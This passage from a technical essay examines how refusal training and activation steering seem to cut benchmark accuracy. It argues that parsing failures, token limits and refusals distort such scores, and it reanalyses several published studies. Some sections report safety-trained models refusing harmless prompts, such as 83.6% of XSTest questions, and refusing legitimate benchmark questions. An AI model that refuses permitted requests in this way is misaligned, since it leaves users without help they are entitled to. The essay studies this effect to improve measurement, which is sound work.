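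Yang and Hou's results also show that the ranking of models can depend on which rejected answers are rechecked. Under automatic marking, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen in mathematics. Yang and Hou then had three language models re-mark many of the answers that the automatic rules had rejected, and accepted an answer as right only if all three agreed. After this re-marking, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

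Yang and Hou caution that the panel checked the two models unevenly, seeing 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected outputs at this limit but only 24 of Qwen's 77. This probably matters less than it seems, because 49 of the 53 unchecked Qwen outputs had stopped before giving a final answer. If the other four were all correct, Qwen's score would rise by only 0.9 points. The token limit is a bigger concern. The models differed by 9.2 points in how often they were cut off, more than DeepSeek's final lead, so a longer limit might reverse the ranking again. Yang and Hou didn't run Qwen's mathematics test at the longer limit.

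### Marking with a language model

A language model can match outputs such as "540,00" and "five hundred and forty dollars" to the answer key without a separate rule for each. In the EuroLLM-22B comparison, the panel's scores were within two points of the human marker's on every benchmark, while the parser's were up to 35 points off.

The model that judges the outputs has to be capable enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 0.6B gave the correct verdict on 50.2% of MMLU outputs, which is about chance, while the 14-billion-parameter version managed 98.6%. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten billion parameters, and letting the models reason before giving a verdict didn't help. Size alone wasn't enough, since a 33-billion-parameter model built for judging other models' answers reached only 66.6%.

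To reduce the compute needed for marking, they trained a small grader with 210 million parameters on about a million outputs that the large model had already marked. Given the question, the output and the correct answer, the grader estimates the probability that the output is right. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

| Test | Parser's verdicts correct | Trained grader's verdicts correct |
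|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 87.7% | 89.8% |

"Correct" here means agreement with the large model, which also supplied the training labels, so the grader may have learned some of its mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a correction for this. If the large model agrees with people at a rate ρ, and its mistakes are independent of the grader's verdicts, then

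agreement with people = (2ρ − 1) × agreement with the large model + 1 − ρ

With ρ at 97.5%, the grader's 98.5% on MMLU drops to about 96%. That is still much better than the parser, but roughly one verdict in 25 differs from a person's.

In 33% of the disagreements between the human markers and the large model, the answer could reasonably be marked either way. Human misreading accounted for another 19%, slightly more than the model's misreading at 17%. Long answers with several intermediate results accounted for 22%, which is a concern for chain-of-thought tests, where such answers are normal.

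An error rate of this size barely affects the accuracy loss measured after a safety intervention, as long as the rate stays constant. However, if the share of right answers that a grader rejects rises from 2.5% to 5% after the intervention, a model whose true accuracy stays at 70% appears to lose almost two percentage points.

A trained grader's error rate can vary from model to model. On GPQA, the small grader graded 93.5% of outputs correctly on average, but only 77.7% of those from OLMo-3 32B. The parser had found no answer in half of that model's GPQA outputs, so their form may have been unusual for the grader too.

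Running the trained grader only when the parser finds no answer takes less compute than running it on every response, but it leaves most of the parser's errors in place. On multiple-choice tests, the combination gave the correct verdict 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the parser alone and 97.7% for the grader alone. Answers that the parser extracted and wrongly rejected never reach the grader.

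Telling the models to write only the answer avoids these extraction problems, but on GSM8K it reduced average accuracy across the 36 models from 73.6% to 43.1%, because it prevented them from working through the problem first. Letting them reason and then asking for a final answer line gave 73.6%, the same as imposing no format.

### Testing the grader

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a comparison of ways to improve mathematical reasoning, uses a marking program that looks first for an answer in a LaTeX box (a command that draws a frame around text), then for text after "the answer is", and then for the last number. LaTeX marks the contents of a box with curly braces, and a fraction inside the box has braces of its own. A simple pattern can fail on these nested braces, so the program counts opening and closing braces to find the end of the box. A developer can test any marking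 program by giving it answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

To test the program, Mirzaei wrote an artificial response containing the correct boxed answer for each of the 1,319 GSM8K and 500 MATH-500 questions. Each response came in six versions, with changes such as extra spaces, a trailing full stop or a different command for fractions. The program marked all 10,914 responses correctly.

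This test is useful and easy to run, but Mirzaei goes too far in concluding that any remaining failures come from the model. Every artificial response had a boxed answer, so the test didn't cover missing boxes, invented questions or truncated text. The test also included no wrong answers, so a program that marked every answer correct would have passed. Mirzaei also says that a grading bug lowers every method's score equally, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama, Qwen and GPT-5 results, where the loss depended heavily on the model.

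Yang and Hou mixed 50 known right answers and 50 known wrong ones into the outputs given to their three judges, and each judge marked all 100 correctly. That rules out a badly broken judge but not a moderately unreliable one. A judge that wrongly rejects 6% of right answers would still accept all 50 about one time in twenty. Automatic rules could already mark the known answers with certainty, so these were probably easier than the disputed answers the judges were there to settle.

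A more demanding test would include a right and a wrong answer to each question in every form that parsers misread, such as different wording, decimal commas and text after the answer. It would still cover only the forms the developer thought of, so someone should also read a random sample of real outputs from both versions of the model, including some that the program marked right. Reading 100 outputs from each version would expose a failure like Llama's on GSM8K almost immediately, but would give only a rough estimate of an error rate of a few percent.

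This checking is possible only if the developer keeps the full text of the outputs. Mirzaei stores every response and marks it again from the stored text during analysis, so anyone who objects to the parser can use a different one without running the models again. Yang and Hou kept the extracted answers for Qwen's mathematics outputs but not the complete responses, which limited what they could recheck.

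## When a safety intervention changes the form of answers

Extraction errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the two versions of a model. A safety intervention can cause such a difference by changing how the model writes.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models trained on mathematics by rewarding right answers. Asked for a runner's average speed, one original model ended with `The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.` The trained version gave the same answer but put the B in a LaTeX box. Lyu ran both models on 500 science questions and scored the saved outputs with several programs copied from public code. Two programs that read only boxes reported a gain of 30.6 points from training. One that also accepted letters in the text reported a gain of 1.0, and one that looked for a line such as "Answer: B" reported a loss of 1.8.

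Lyu then wrote a program that accepts an answer in a box or in the text, and scored both models with it. Over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so a change of format accounted for 82% of it. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, partly because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. A change of format can also produce an apparent loss. In a pilot with a Llama model, training moved answers to places that even Lyu's program didn't check, and the measured score fell by 19 points. A safety intervention that moves answers out of the expected place would appear to reduce ability in the same way.

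### How interventions change what a model writes

Steering can make a model's writing incoherent. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small pilot study, a model steered to "be more creative" kept repeating words such as "ideas" and "creative" when asked for a story about a magical forest. A model that loops like this during an arithmetic problem may never reach an answer. Milder damage can leave the answer correct but in the wrong format. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates a model's activations instead of adding a vector, found that steered models often solved the problems in a small arithmetic test but missed the expected format. Their scores were much lower under strict matching than under flexible matching.

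Broken text can also make an intervention look safer than it is, because a model that writes nonsense gives no harmful or flattering advice. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy under steering, therefore tracks, alongside its main results, the share of outputs that reach the 512-token limit and the share that are empty, shorter than 20 characters or highly repetitive.

Refusal training can shorten a model's reasoning or remove it. One common dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a fixed, brief thought and an immediate refusal. Such examples are quick to train on; Huang and colleagues needed 1.47 times as much training time for a dataset with long reasoning. But a model trained on them may also start answering mathematics questions without the reasoning it needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw this happen without any safety data. They trained a model in one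 pass on a mixture in which about half the examples had no reasoning, and the model then left its reasoning empty on 23.6% of the questions where they had asked it to think.

A model that skips its reasoning steps gets more questions wrong, and a better parser won't help because the answers are usually still readable. The loss in accuracy is real for anyone who uses the model that way, though the model might still solve the problems if it were made to write out the steps. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short reasoning traces in the safety data improved safety about as much as long ones, while data with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or damaged the model's reasoning.

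Safety-trained models also refuse harmless questions, and a benchmark usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained on DirectRefusal refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions worded to resemble dangerous ones. Some benchmark questions could also trigger refusals, such as those in MMLU's computer security and virology subjects. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of safety-related law, found that models often refused in its category on legal rights and obligations, where their accuracy was also lower. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised every model's accuracy, possibly by reducing refusals in some of them. A few-shot benchmark may therefore understate how often models will refuse users.

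The best evidence that refusals can hide knowledge comes from Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*. They asked models how people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries answer survey questions, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the real survey average. On 29 sensitive questions, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused 9.3%, 18.6% and then 35.7% of the time after three successive training stages. The answers it did give scored 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67. Counting refusals as zero would have made the last stage appear to lower the score from 0.55 to 0.43, even though the answers given were no worse.

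That comparison alone proves little, because the questions a model still answers may be the easier ones. But Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options when refusing. Across their models, these probabilities were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690).

Scores can be distorted whether an intervention makes answers longer or shorter. A model trained to check each request against a safety policy before answering will write more and may hit the token limit more often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that evaluators often copy the limit from a set-up for models that don't reason at length. It recommends checking how often outputs hit the limit before trusting any score. Even a generous limit can be too low for hard questions. *Reasoning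 Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, its four reasoning models had fewer than 1% of their outputs cut off on MATH500 but between 7% and 11% on AIME.

An intervention that shortens a model's output can falsely appear to improve accuracy if the token limit cuts off the base model's longer answers. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the base model typically wrote about 1,000 words of reasoning, and a fine-tuned version wrote 150. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the base model failed to reach an answer on 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8%. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2%. At the shorter limit, fine-tuning would have appeared to raise accuracy greatly.

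Leaving out unfinished answers would bias the scores upward. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports accuracy on all questions, on those each model finished, and on those all the models finished. The last measure compares models on the same questions, but few questions may remain at low limits.

### The accuracy drop in "Mind the Performance Gap"

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, February 2026), a study of steering, shows that a large drop can be hard to interpret when an intervention also damages the text. The study tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user types a request such as "be funny". The tool generates texts that do and don't show the behaviour, and finds which features (directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts) differ between them. It then chooses new values for those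 features and applies them while the model writes.

The researchers used 14 requests. Ten concerned style, such as being concise or motivational, and four had some bearing on safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. The study therefore tests steering as a means of control and doesn't try to make a model safer. The researchers took a random subset of 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. They paired every question with each of the 14 requests under four conditions, which produced 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of each response from 1 to 5.

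| Condition | 8B accuracy | 8B coherence | 70B accuracy | 70B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Auto Steer and prompt together | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

Compared with prompting, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 19.9 points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one. Sampling error can't explain these drops. Even if the 14 requests added no information, so that each score rested on 171 independent answers, the unpaired standard errors would be 5.3 and 4.3 points. Both drops would then be more than three standard errors from zero.

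The 2.1-point gain from prompting on the smaller model may be noise. Each question has 14 answers per condition, and if the noise divides between questions and answers roughly as Wang found on MATH500, the paired standard error is about 1.8 points. Sprejer and colleagues sensibly treat prompting and no request as equivalent. Even a real gain could arise because extra instructions can make a model follow the answer format more closely. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), one automatic method of improving the prompt raised a Gemma model's score by 6.1 points, but the gain fell to 1.5 points after a second language model extracted the answers from responses initially marked as failures.

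The large drop is harder to interpret because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had no valid answer tag, the marker they used to find the model's choice. They mention that missing tags "strongly correlated with incoherent responses", but don't say in the paper or its appendix how many were missing. If steering left the smaller model's knowledge untouched but 30% of its right answers lost their tags, accuracy would fall from 66.2% to 46.3%, which is the whole drop. For the larger model, losing the tags on about 16% of right answers would account for the whole drop.

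The next table shows how accurate the tagged answers must have been for various shares of missing tags. The middle column is for "educational and accessible", the request with the lowest score.

| Responses without a tag | 8B, all requests | 8B, "educational" | 70B, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.3% | 24.7% | 73.4% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 27.4% | 81.6% |
| 15% | 54.5% | 29.1% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 35.3% | impossible |
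| 60% | impossible | 61.8% | impossible |

Failure rates in this range do occur. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' parser found no answer in a quarter of one Llama model's unsteered arithmetic outputs. But a response with a missing tag doesn't necessarily contain a correct answer. The smaller model's steered responses averaged 2.2 out of 5 for coherence, so many of them probably broke down before reaching any answer. Those breakdowns are failures of the steered model, though they aren't evidence that it lost its knowledge of law or chemistry.

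The score of 24.7% for "educational" is easy to misread in the same way. It is almost exactly chance level, which would suggest that steering had wiped out the model's knowledge if every response had a tag. But if 60% had none, the model got 62% of the others right, close to its 66.1% without steering.

A model can score at chance because it favors one answer letter, even when every answer is readable. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a heavily compressed model that scored 22.97% on MMLU after answering "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. Its developers concluded that the letters were a poor test of the model and switched to comparing the probabilities it gave to the full text of each option.

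Responses rated 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 70–90% of the time. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering methods "fundamentally disrupt the computational processes underlying accurate reasoning", but their marking rule would produce some of this link even if the model's reasoning were intact. Incoherent responses were more likely to lack a tag, and a response without a tag was always marked wrong.

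They also tested only one tool, at its default strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards honesty and found an MMLU loss of about 3 points with one method and 16 with another. Their advice to try a prompt first has better support. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, task scores and safety. Any activation-steering method that produced more of the desired behaviour than a well-written prompt also produced more side effects.

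The study is good evidence that Auto Steer at its default strength made these models much less useful on this test. It doesn't show how much of the loss came from worse reasoning, but counting the missing tags in the saved responses would largely settle that.

### Whether lost format is a real cost

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Primus-Merged, a language model for security work, scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. People disagree about which score should count when a safety intervention causes such a gap.

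On one view, the strict score is the right one to use. If a hospital's software expects a diagnosis code on the last line and the model stops writing one, the software fails, even if the model could have given the correct code. Following an output format is also part of following instructions, which developers advertise as a separate ability.

Others reply that knowing an answer and presenting it correctly are separate skills, and that a single score for both misleads developers about what went wrong. A model that has lost chemistry knowledge may need different training data or a gentler intervention, while one that has stopped writing "The answer is" may need only a different prompt. Kirouane and Petrocheilos initially found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models appeared to lose commonsense ability, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter,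 the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the finding.

Their attempt to repair a model's format gives the best evidence on how separable the two skills are. One of their Greek reasoning models left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of 5,156 questions. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each and rewarding correctness, the presence of the answer line and finishing within the token limit. The share of missing lines fell to 2.5%. A control model trained the same way on the same prompts but with random rewards still left out the line 22.1% of the time, so extra training alone doesn't explain the repair. The repair took about 78 GPU-hours.

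Training each version with only one seed would normally be a serious weakness, since the earlier three-seed experiment showed how much this rate can vary by chance. But they also trained two versions with additional rewards for the language of the reasoning, and missing lines fell to 5.6% and 2.8%. The rate therefore fell in three versions while staying flat in the control, which is fairly convincing, at least for this one family of models.

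Accuracy rose much less, from 73.7% to 77.2%, compared with 74.0% for the control. The marking program searches the rest of the text when the answer line is missing, so it had probably already given credit for many of the unlabelled answers. Training also rewarded correct answers, so even this small rise may not be due to format alone.

A smaller repair on a second model, adding 2% of examples that ended with a proper answer line, cut missing lines from 70% to 26%. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's average on nine Greek benchmarks from 61.2% to 53.9%, and the repair raised it to 58.0%, still 3.2 points below where it started. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the loss to format. But those benchmarks compare the probabilities of the answer options and never require an answer line, so unread answers can't have caused the loss, and something else must have changed too.

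Whether to count unreadable answers against a safety intervention depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to release a particular version should count every answer that the product's software can't read, because these failures will affect users until someone fixes them. But that count is poor evidence that refusal training damages reasoning. If the developer repairs the format with more training, they should measure safety again, since the new training may weaken the refusals.

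### Reporting the change in parts

A developer can serve both purposes by sorting every output into one of five groups: right answer, wrong answer, no readable answer, refusal, or cut off at the token limit. Some outputs fit more than one group, so the developer needs to decide in advance which group takes priority. A sensible rule is to count an output as answered if it states a final answer, even after an apology, and otherwise to check first whether it was cut off and then whether it was a refusal.

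The table shows invented counts for 500 questions before and after refusal training. Each row covers the questions that had a given result before training.

| Before training | Right after | Wrong answer after | No readable answer after | Refusal after | Cut off after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 297 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 350 |
| **Wrong answer** | 8 | 115 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 135 |
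| **Unreadable or cut off** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| **Total** | 310 | 138 | 27 | 15 | 10 | 500 |

The score falls from 70% to 62%. The number of wrong answers rises only from 135 to 138, but this understates how much of the drop came from new mistakes, because 12 questions that the model used to get wrong now have no answer. Comparing each question's result before and after the intervention avoids this problem.

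Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give an exact way to do it, which they developed for models that revise their own answers:

total change = change where both answers are readable + right answers recovered − right answers lost

Where both answers are readable, the model lost 20 right answers and gained 8, a net loss of 12 questions, or 2.4 points. It gained 1.0 point by recovering 5 answers that had been unreadable or cut off. It lost another 33 right answers, or 6.6 points, because the new output had no answer. Unreadable text accounts for 3.6 of those points, refusals for 2.2 and the token limit for 0.8. The net change is −8.0 points.

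The paired formula gives a 95% interval of −11.1 to −4.9 points for the whole change, so this imaginary developer can be confident that the model now scores lower. The interval for the −2.4 points is −4.5 to −0.3, which is much weaker evidence that the model gives worse answers.

The split can change a study's conclusion. When Chen and colleagues used prompts that often led to cut-off answers, self-revision appeared to harm accuracy, but with better prompts it appeared to help. In both cases, accuracy changed little on questions whose answers were readable both before and after revision. Nearly all of the swing came from answers that became readable or unreadable.

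They warn against treating the both-readable part as the pure effect on reasoning. The intervention affects which questions count as both-readable, and if it breaks the text mainly on hard questions, the remaining ones will be easier than the full set. They suggest bounds for the true change, which in the example run from −9.0 to −1.4 points. These bounds are too narrow because they omit some cases, such as a wrong answer whose unreadable replacement was right. Allowing for every possibility widens the range to between −11.0 and +2.4 points.

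That range is wide, but it depends on only 67 outputs without a readable answer, 15 from before training and 52 from after. A person could read them in an hour or two and would probably find a clear answer in many of them. For outputs that stop short of an answer, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the model had written and forced it to finish in a valid format. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the both-readable part. Forcing an answer is a slightly different test, since the model might not have chosen that answer by itself. A developer should force answers from both versions of the model and report the result next to the ordinary score.

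## Published cost estimates that disagree

Papers on the safety cost of reasoning models mostly publish total scores, so readers can't split a change into parts like these. They can still work out how much of a reported cost could come from sampling error, and compare that cost with other measurements of the same model or training data.

### *Safety Tax* with error bars

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, each for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One copy was trained on DirectRefusal, the dataset of brief fixed thoughts and immediate refusals, and the other on examples from SafeChain, which contain long reasoning about a request before the refusal. Huang and colleagues report one score per model and test, so the 95% intervals below come from the formula for independent runs.

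| Test | Questions | Before | After SafeChain | Change | After DirectRefusal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 40.0% | 30.0% | −10.0 ± 24.0 | 13.3% | −26.7 ± 21.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 58.6% | 51.5% | −7.1 ± 9.8 | 35.4% | −23.2 ± 9.6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6% | 87.4% | −4.2 ± 3.8 | 48.8% | −42.8 ± 5.0 |
| Plain average | | 63.4% | 56.3% | −7.1 ± 8.7 | 32.5% | −30.9 ± 8.0 |

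The average score fell by 7.1 points after SafeChain training, with an interval from a loss of 15.8 to a gain of 1.6. Most of that width comes from AIME, which contributes 84% of the variance because it has a third of the weight in the average but only 30 of the 728 questions. The model answered 38 fewer questions correctly after training, and only three of those were on AIME.

Weighting each change by its precision (one divided by its variance) gives a loss of 4.7 ± 3.5 points, a range that excludes zero. But MATH500 gets 85% of the weight and AIME only 2%, so the result mostly reflects MATH500. It can't replace an equal-weight average for a reader who cares equally about the three kinds of task.

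A paired analysis might narrow the interval for the difference in plain averages just enough to exclude zero. The interval shrinks to ±6.2 points if the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), the rule of thumb for two similar models. SafeChain data therefore probably did lower this model's scores, by between one and thirteen points. That range leaves out variation between training seeds, because Huang and colleagues report only one trained model per dataset.

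The DirectRefusal loss is more than seven standard errors from zero on average, and nearly 17 on MATH500. Sampling error can't explain it.

Huang and colleagues also ran GPQA on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Training on SafeChain data lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 1.0 point (2 questions) and that of LIMO by 8.1 points (16 questions). Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's text, which would make the training data more familiar to it. The idea is reasonable, but these results barely support it, because the 7.1-point gap between the two losses is only one standard error. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points, or three standard errors.

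### The same model, measured again

In February 2026, Yingsha Xie, Tiansheng Huang (lead author on *Safety Tax*) and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Both papers describe five passes of full fine-tuning with the same learning rate, and both groups tested with the LM Evaluation Harness.

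| Test | Before, Huang | Before, Xie | After, Huang | After, Xie | Cost, Huang | Cost, Xie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6% | 60.1% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% | 74.4% | 42.8 | 18.2 |

The GPQA results are almost identical, and both refusal-trained models answered 70 of the 198 questions correctly. The results on the other two tests differ, each in a different place.

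On AIME, the two groups' scores differed before any safety training. The same public model solved 12 problems for one group and 8 for the other, a gap of 13 points. With one answer per problem, run-to-run variation would typically produce a gap of about nine points between two runs, so 13 isn't very surprising. Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together could also contribute, since competition problems need the longest solutions. Huang and colleagues don't state their limit. Whatever the cause, the lower starting score accounts for most of the difference between the AIME cost estimates of 27 points and 7.

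On MATH500, the scores match before refusal training and differ only after it. Huang and colleagues' refusal-trained model solved 244 of the 500 problems (48.8%), and Xie and colleagues' solved 372 of the same problems (74.4%), a difference of more than eight standard errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model behind s1.1-32B scored 65.2% before its reasoning training. Measured against that score, their result implies that refusal training removed more than the entire gain from reasoning training, while Xie and colleagues' result implies that the model kept about a third of the gain.

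A tighter token limit can't explain this gap, because the group with the known limit of 5,000 got the *higher* score. Huang and colleagues would have needed an even lower limit, which is hard to square with their 40% on AIME. Two explanations remain plausible:

- **The marking differed.** Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. MATH500 answers are free-form expressions, which a rule-based parser can easily miss if training changes how the model presents them. This would also explain why the scores agreed before training.
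- **The trained models differed.** Each group trained its own copy, on different hardware and presumably with a different random seed. Xie and colleagues' own results suggest how much this can matter. In two experiments, they trained a smaller model on what appears to be the same amount of unmodified DirectRefusal data, 600 examples, and the accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

The matching GPQA scores are some evidence that the gap in mathematics scores comes from marking, since two models that differed so much in mathematics might be expected to differ in science too. The evidence is weak because a GPQA score has a standard error of more than three points. Running the same marking program on both sets of saved outputs would show which explanation is right.

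### Scores below chance

Xie and colleagues ran most of their experiments on s1.1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They argue that safety training does harm when another model has written the examples, because the text is unlike anything the model being trained would write. They propose having the model being trained rewrite the examples in its own words first.

Besides DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues used two datasets with longer reasoning. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 examples in which a DeepSeek model reasons about written safety policies. R1-ACT has 959 examples that restate the problem, assess whether it is harmful and then reason towards a response. The table gives some of the scores, including those of an ordinary Qwen chat model that Xie and colleagues added for reference.

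| Model | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 19.2% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| s1.1-7B | 39.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 28.7% |
| s1.1-7B + DirectRefusal | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| s1.1-7B + STAR-1 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 66.3% | 11.0% |
| s1.1-7B + STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 7.6% |
| s1.1-7B + R1-ACT | 24.7% | 20.0% | 35.2% | 4.3% |

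(A single run of MATH500 can't give 54.3%, which may be a misprint.)

The MMLU-Pro score of 4.3% after R1-ACT training can't be a measure of knowledge. A model that had forgotten everything would still score about 11% by guessing, with a standard error of 0.3 points on 12,032 questions. The reported score is more than 20 standard errors below that.

The 4.3% score implies a minimum share of outputs with no answer that the evaluator could read. If the readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, which would be right 11% of the time, they made up at most 4.3/11, or 39%, of the outputs, so at least 61% had no readable answer. If the readable answers were right 28.7% of the time, which was the model's score before training, that share rises to 85%. For the 7.6% score after training on the rewritten STAR-1 data, the guessing assumption gives a minimum of 31%.

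The arithmetic doesn't show why the answers were missing. The model may have run into the 5,000-token limit, refused the questions, or put its answers where the evaluator didn't find them. Xie and colleagues also ran XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The R1-ACT model scored 81.2% for not refusing them, compared with about 50% for the DirectRefusal and STAR-1 models. If refusals were the main problem on MMLU-Pro, the R1-ACT model should have done best of the three, but it did worst. Unusual formatting also seems an unlikely explanation if GPT-4o-mini read each output in full. The token limit therefore seems the most likely cause, especially since R1-ACT trains the model to add a harmfulness assessment to its reasoning, which uses more tokens. Counting the outputs that reached 5,000 tokens would test this directly.

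The problem probably began before the safety training. s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the ordinary Qwen model's score, although it was far ahead in mathematics. Training a model to reason for longer is quite likely to produce answers that don't fit in 5,000 tokens, which would lower its score, but it is unlikely to erase half of what the model knows about law and biology.

The Qwen row has a different fault. Wang and colleagues tested the same public model and measured 65.2% on MATH500, where Xie and colleagues measured 19.2%. Neither group had fine-tuned it, so the 46-point gap comes entirely from the test set-up. The GSM8K score is also suspicious, because a model that solves 65% of competition problems should not miss 40% of grade-school ones. On MMLU-Pro, however, Xie and colleagues scored this model six points higher than Wang and colleagues did. Their set-up seems to have parsed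 the Qwen model's answers well on MMLU-Pro and badly on MATH500, and the reverse for s1.1-7B. A change in writing style after safety training could move scores just as far.

One more result gives a rough idea of the noise. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The model's average safety score stayed at 38.3%, but its GPQA score rose by 3.5 points, or seven questions, and its MATH500 score fell by 2.6 points. Training that has no visible effect on safety shouldn't teach a model graduate-level science, so changes of this size on these tests deserve little attention.

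That row is also odd because its GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores, and all three scores behind its safety average, match the untrained model's to the first decimal. The same method and settings raised safety to 98.7% with the rewritten data. Perhaps the added weights never took effect in that row's run, which would make it an accidental rerun of the original model. Some of the figures may also be copies.

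### What other groups measured with SafeChain and STAR-1

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset that Huang and colleagues later sampled, and concluded that training on it preserves performance on six mathematics and coding tests. Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this, but the two groups ran different interventions. Jiang and colleagues made two passes over all 40,000 examples, more than half of which answer harmless requests. Huang and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests, at five times the learning rate.

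Several groups have since retested both datasets as baselines for their own methods. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares them with reinforcement learning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeChain with PreSafe, which trains a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse. The table lists all the estimates. "DeepSeek" refers to the small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, and a dash marks a figure missing from the paper's description of its tests.

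| Training data | Measured by | Base model | Change in average score | Questions per test | Answers per question | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B; 8B | +4.6; +5.8 | 30 to 1,319 | 1 | – |
| SafeChain | Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B; 7B | −4.2; −0.7 | 30 to 12,000 | 1 | – |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B; 7B | −2.9; +0.2 | 30 to 12,000 | 1 | – |
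| SafeChain, 1,000 harmful requests | Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | −7.1 | 30 to 500 | 1 | – |
| SafeChain, one pass | Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B; Qwen3-8B | −1.8; −3.0 | 30 to 500 | up to 64 | 32,000 |
| SafeChain | Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | +0.3 | 30 to 500 | 1 | – |
| STAR-1 | Wang and colleagues | Five DeepSeek models, 1.5B to 32B | −3.0 to +1.3 | 30 to 12,000 | 1 | – |
| STAR-1 | Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B; Qwen3-8B | 0.0; +0.5 | 30 to 500 | up to 64 | 32,000 |
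| STAR-1 | Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | −17.1 | 198 to 12,032 | – | 5,000 |

(The 64 is an inference. Jia and colleagues report AIME scores such as 46.30%, which is 889 right answers out of 1,920, or 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The average for Chen and colleagues leaves out their coding tests. They describe generating one answer per question, although a score such as their 42.2% on GPQA would need more than one.)

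These averages cover different mixes of tests, so a fairer comparison holds the model fixed. Four groups tested DeepSeek's 7B model before and after SafeChain training:

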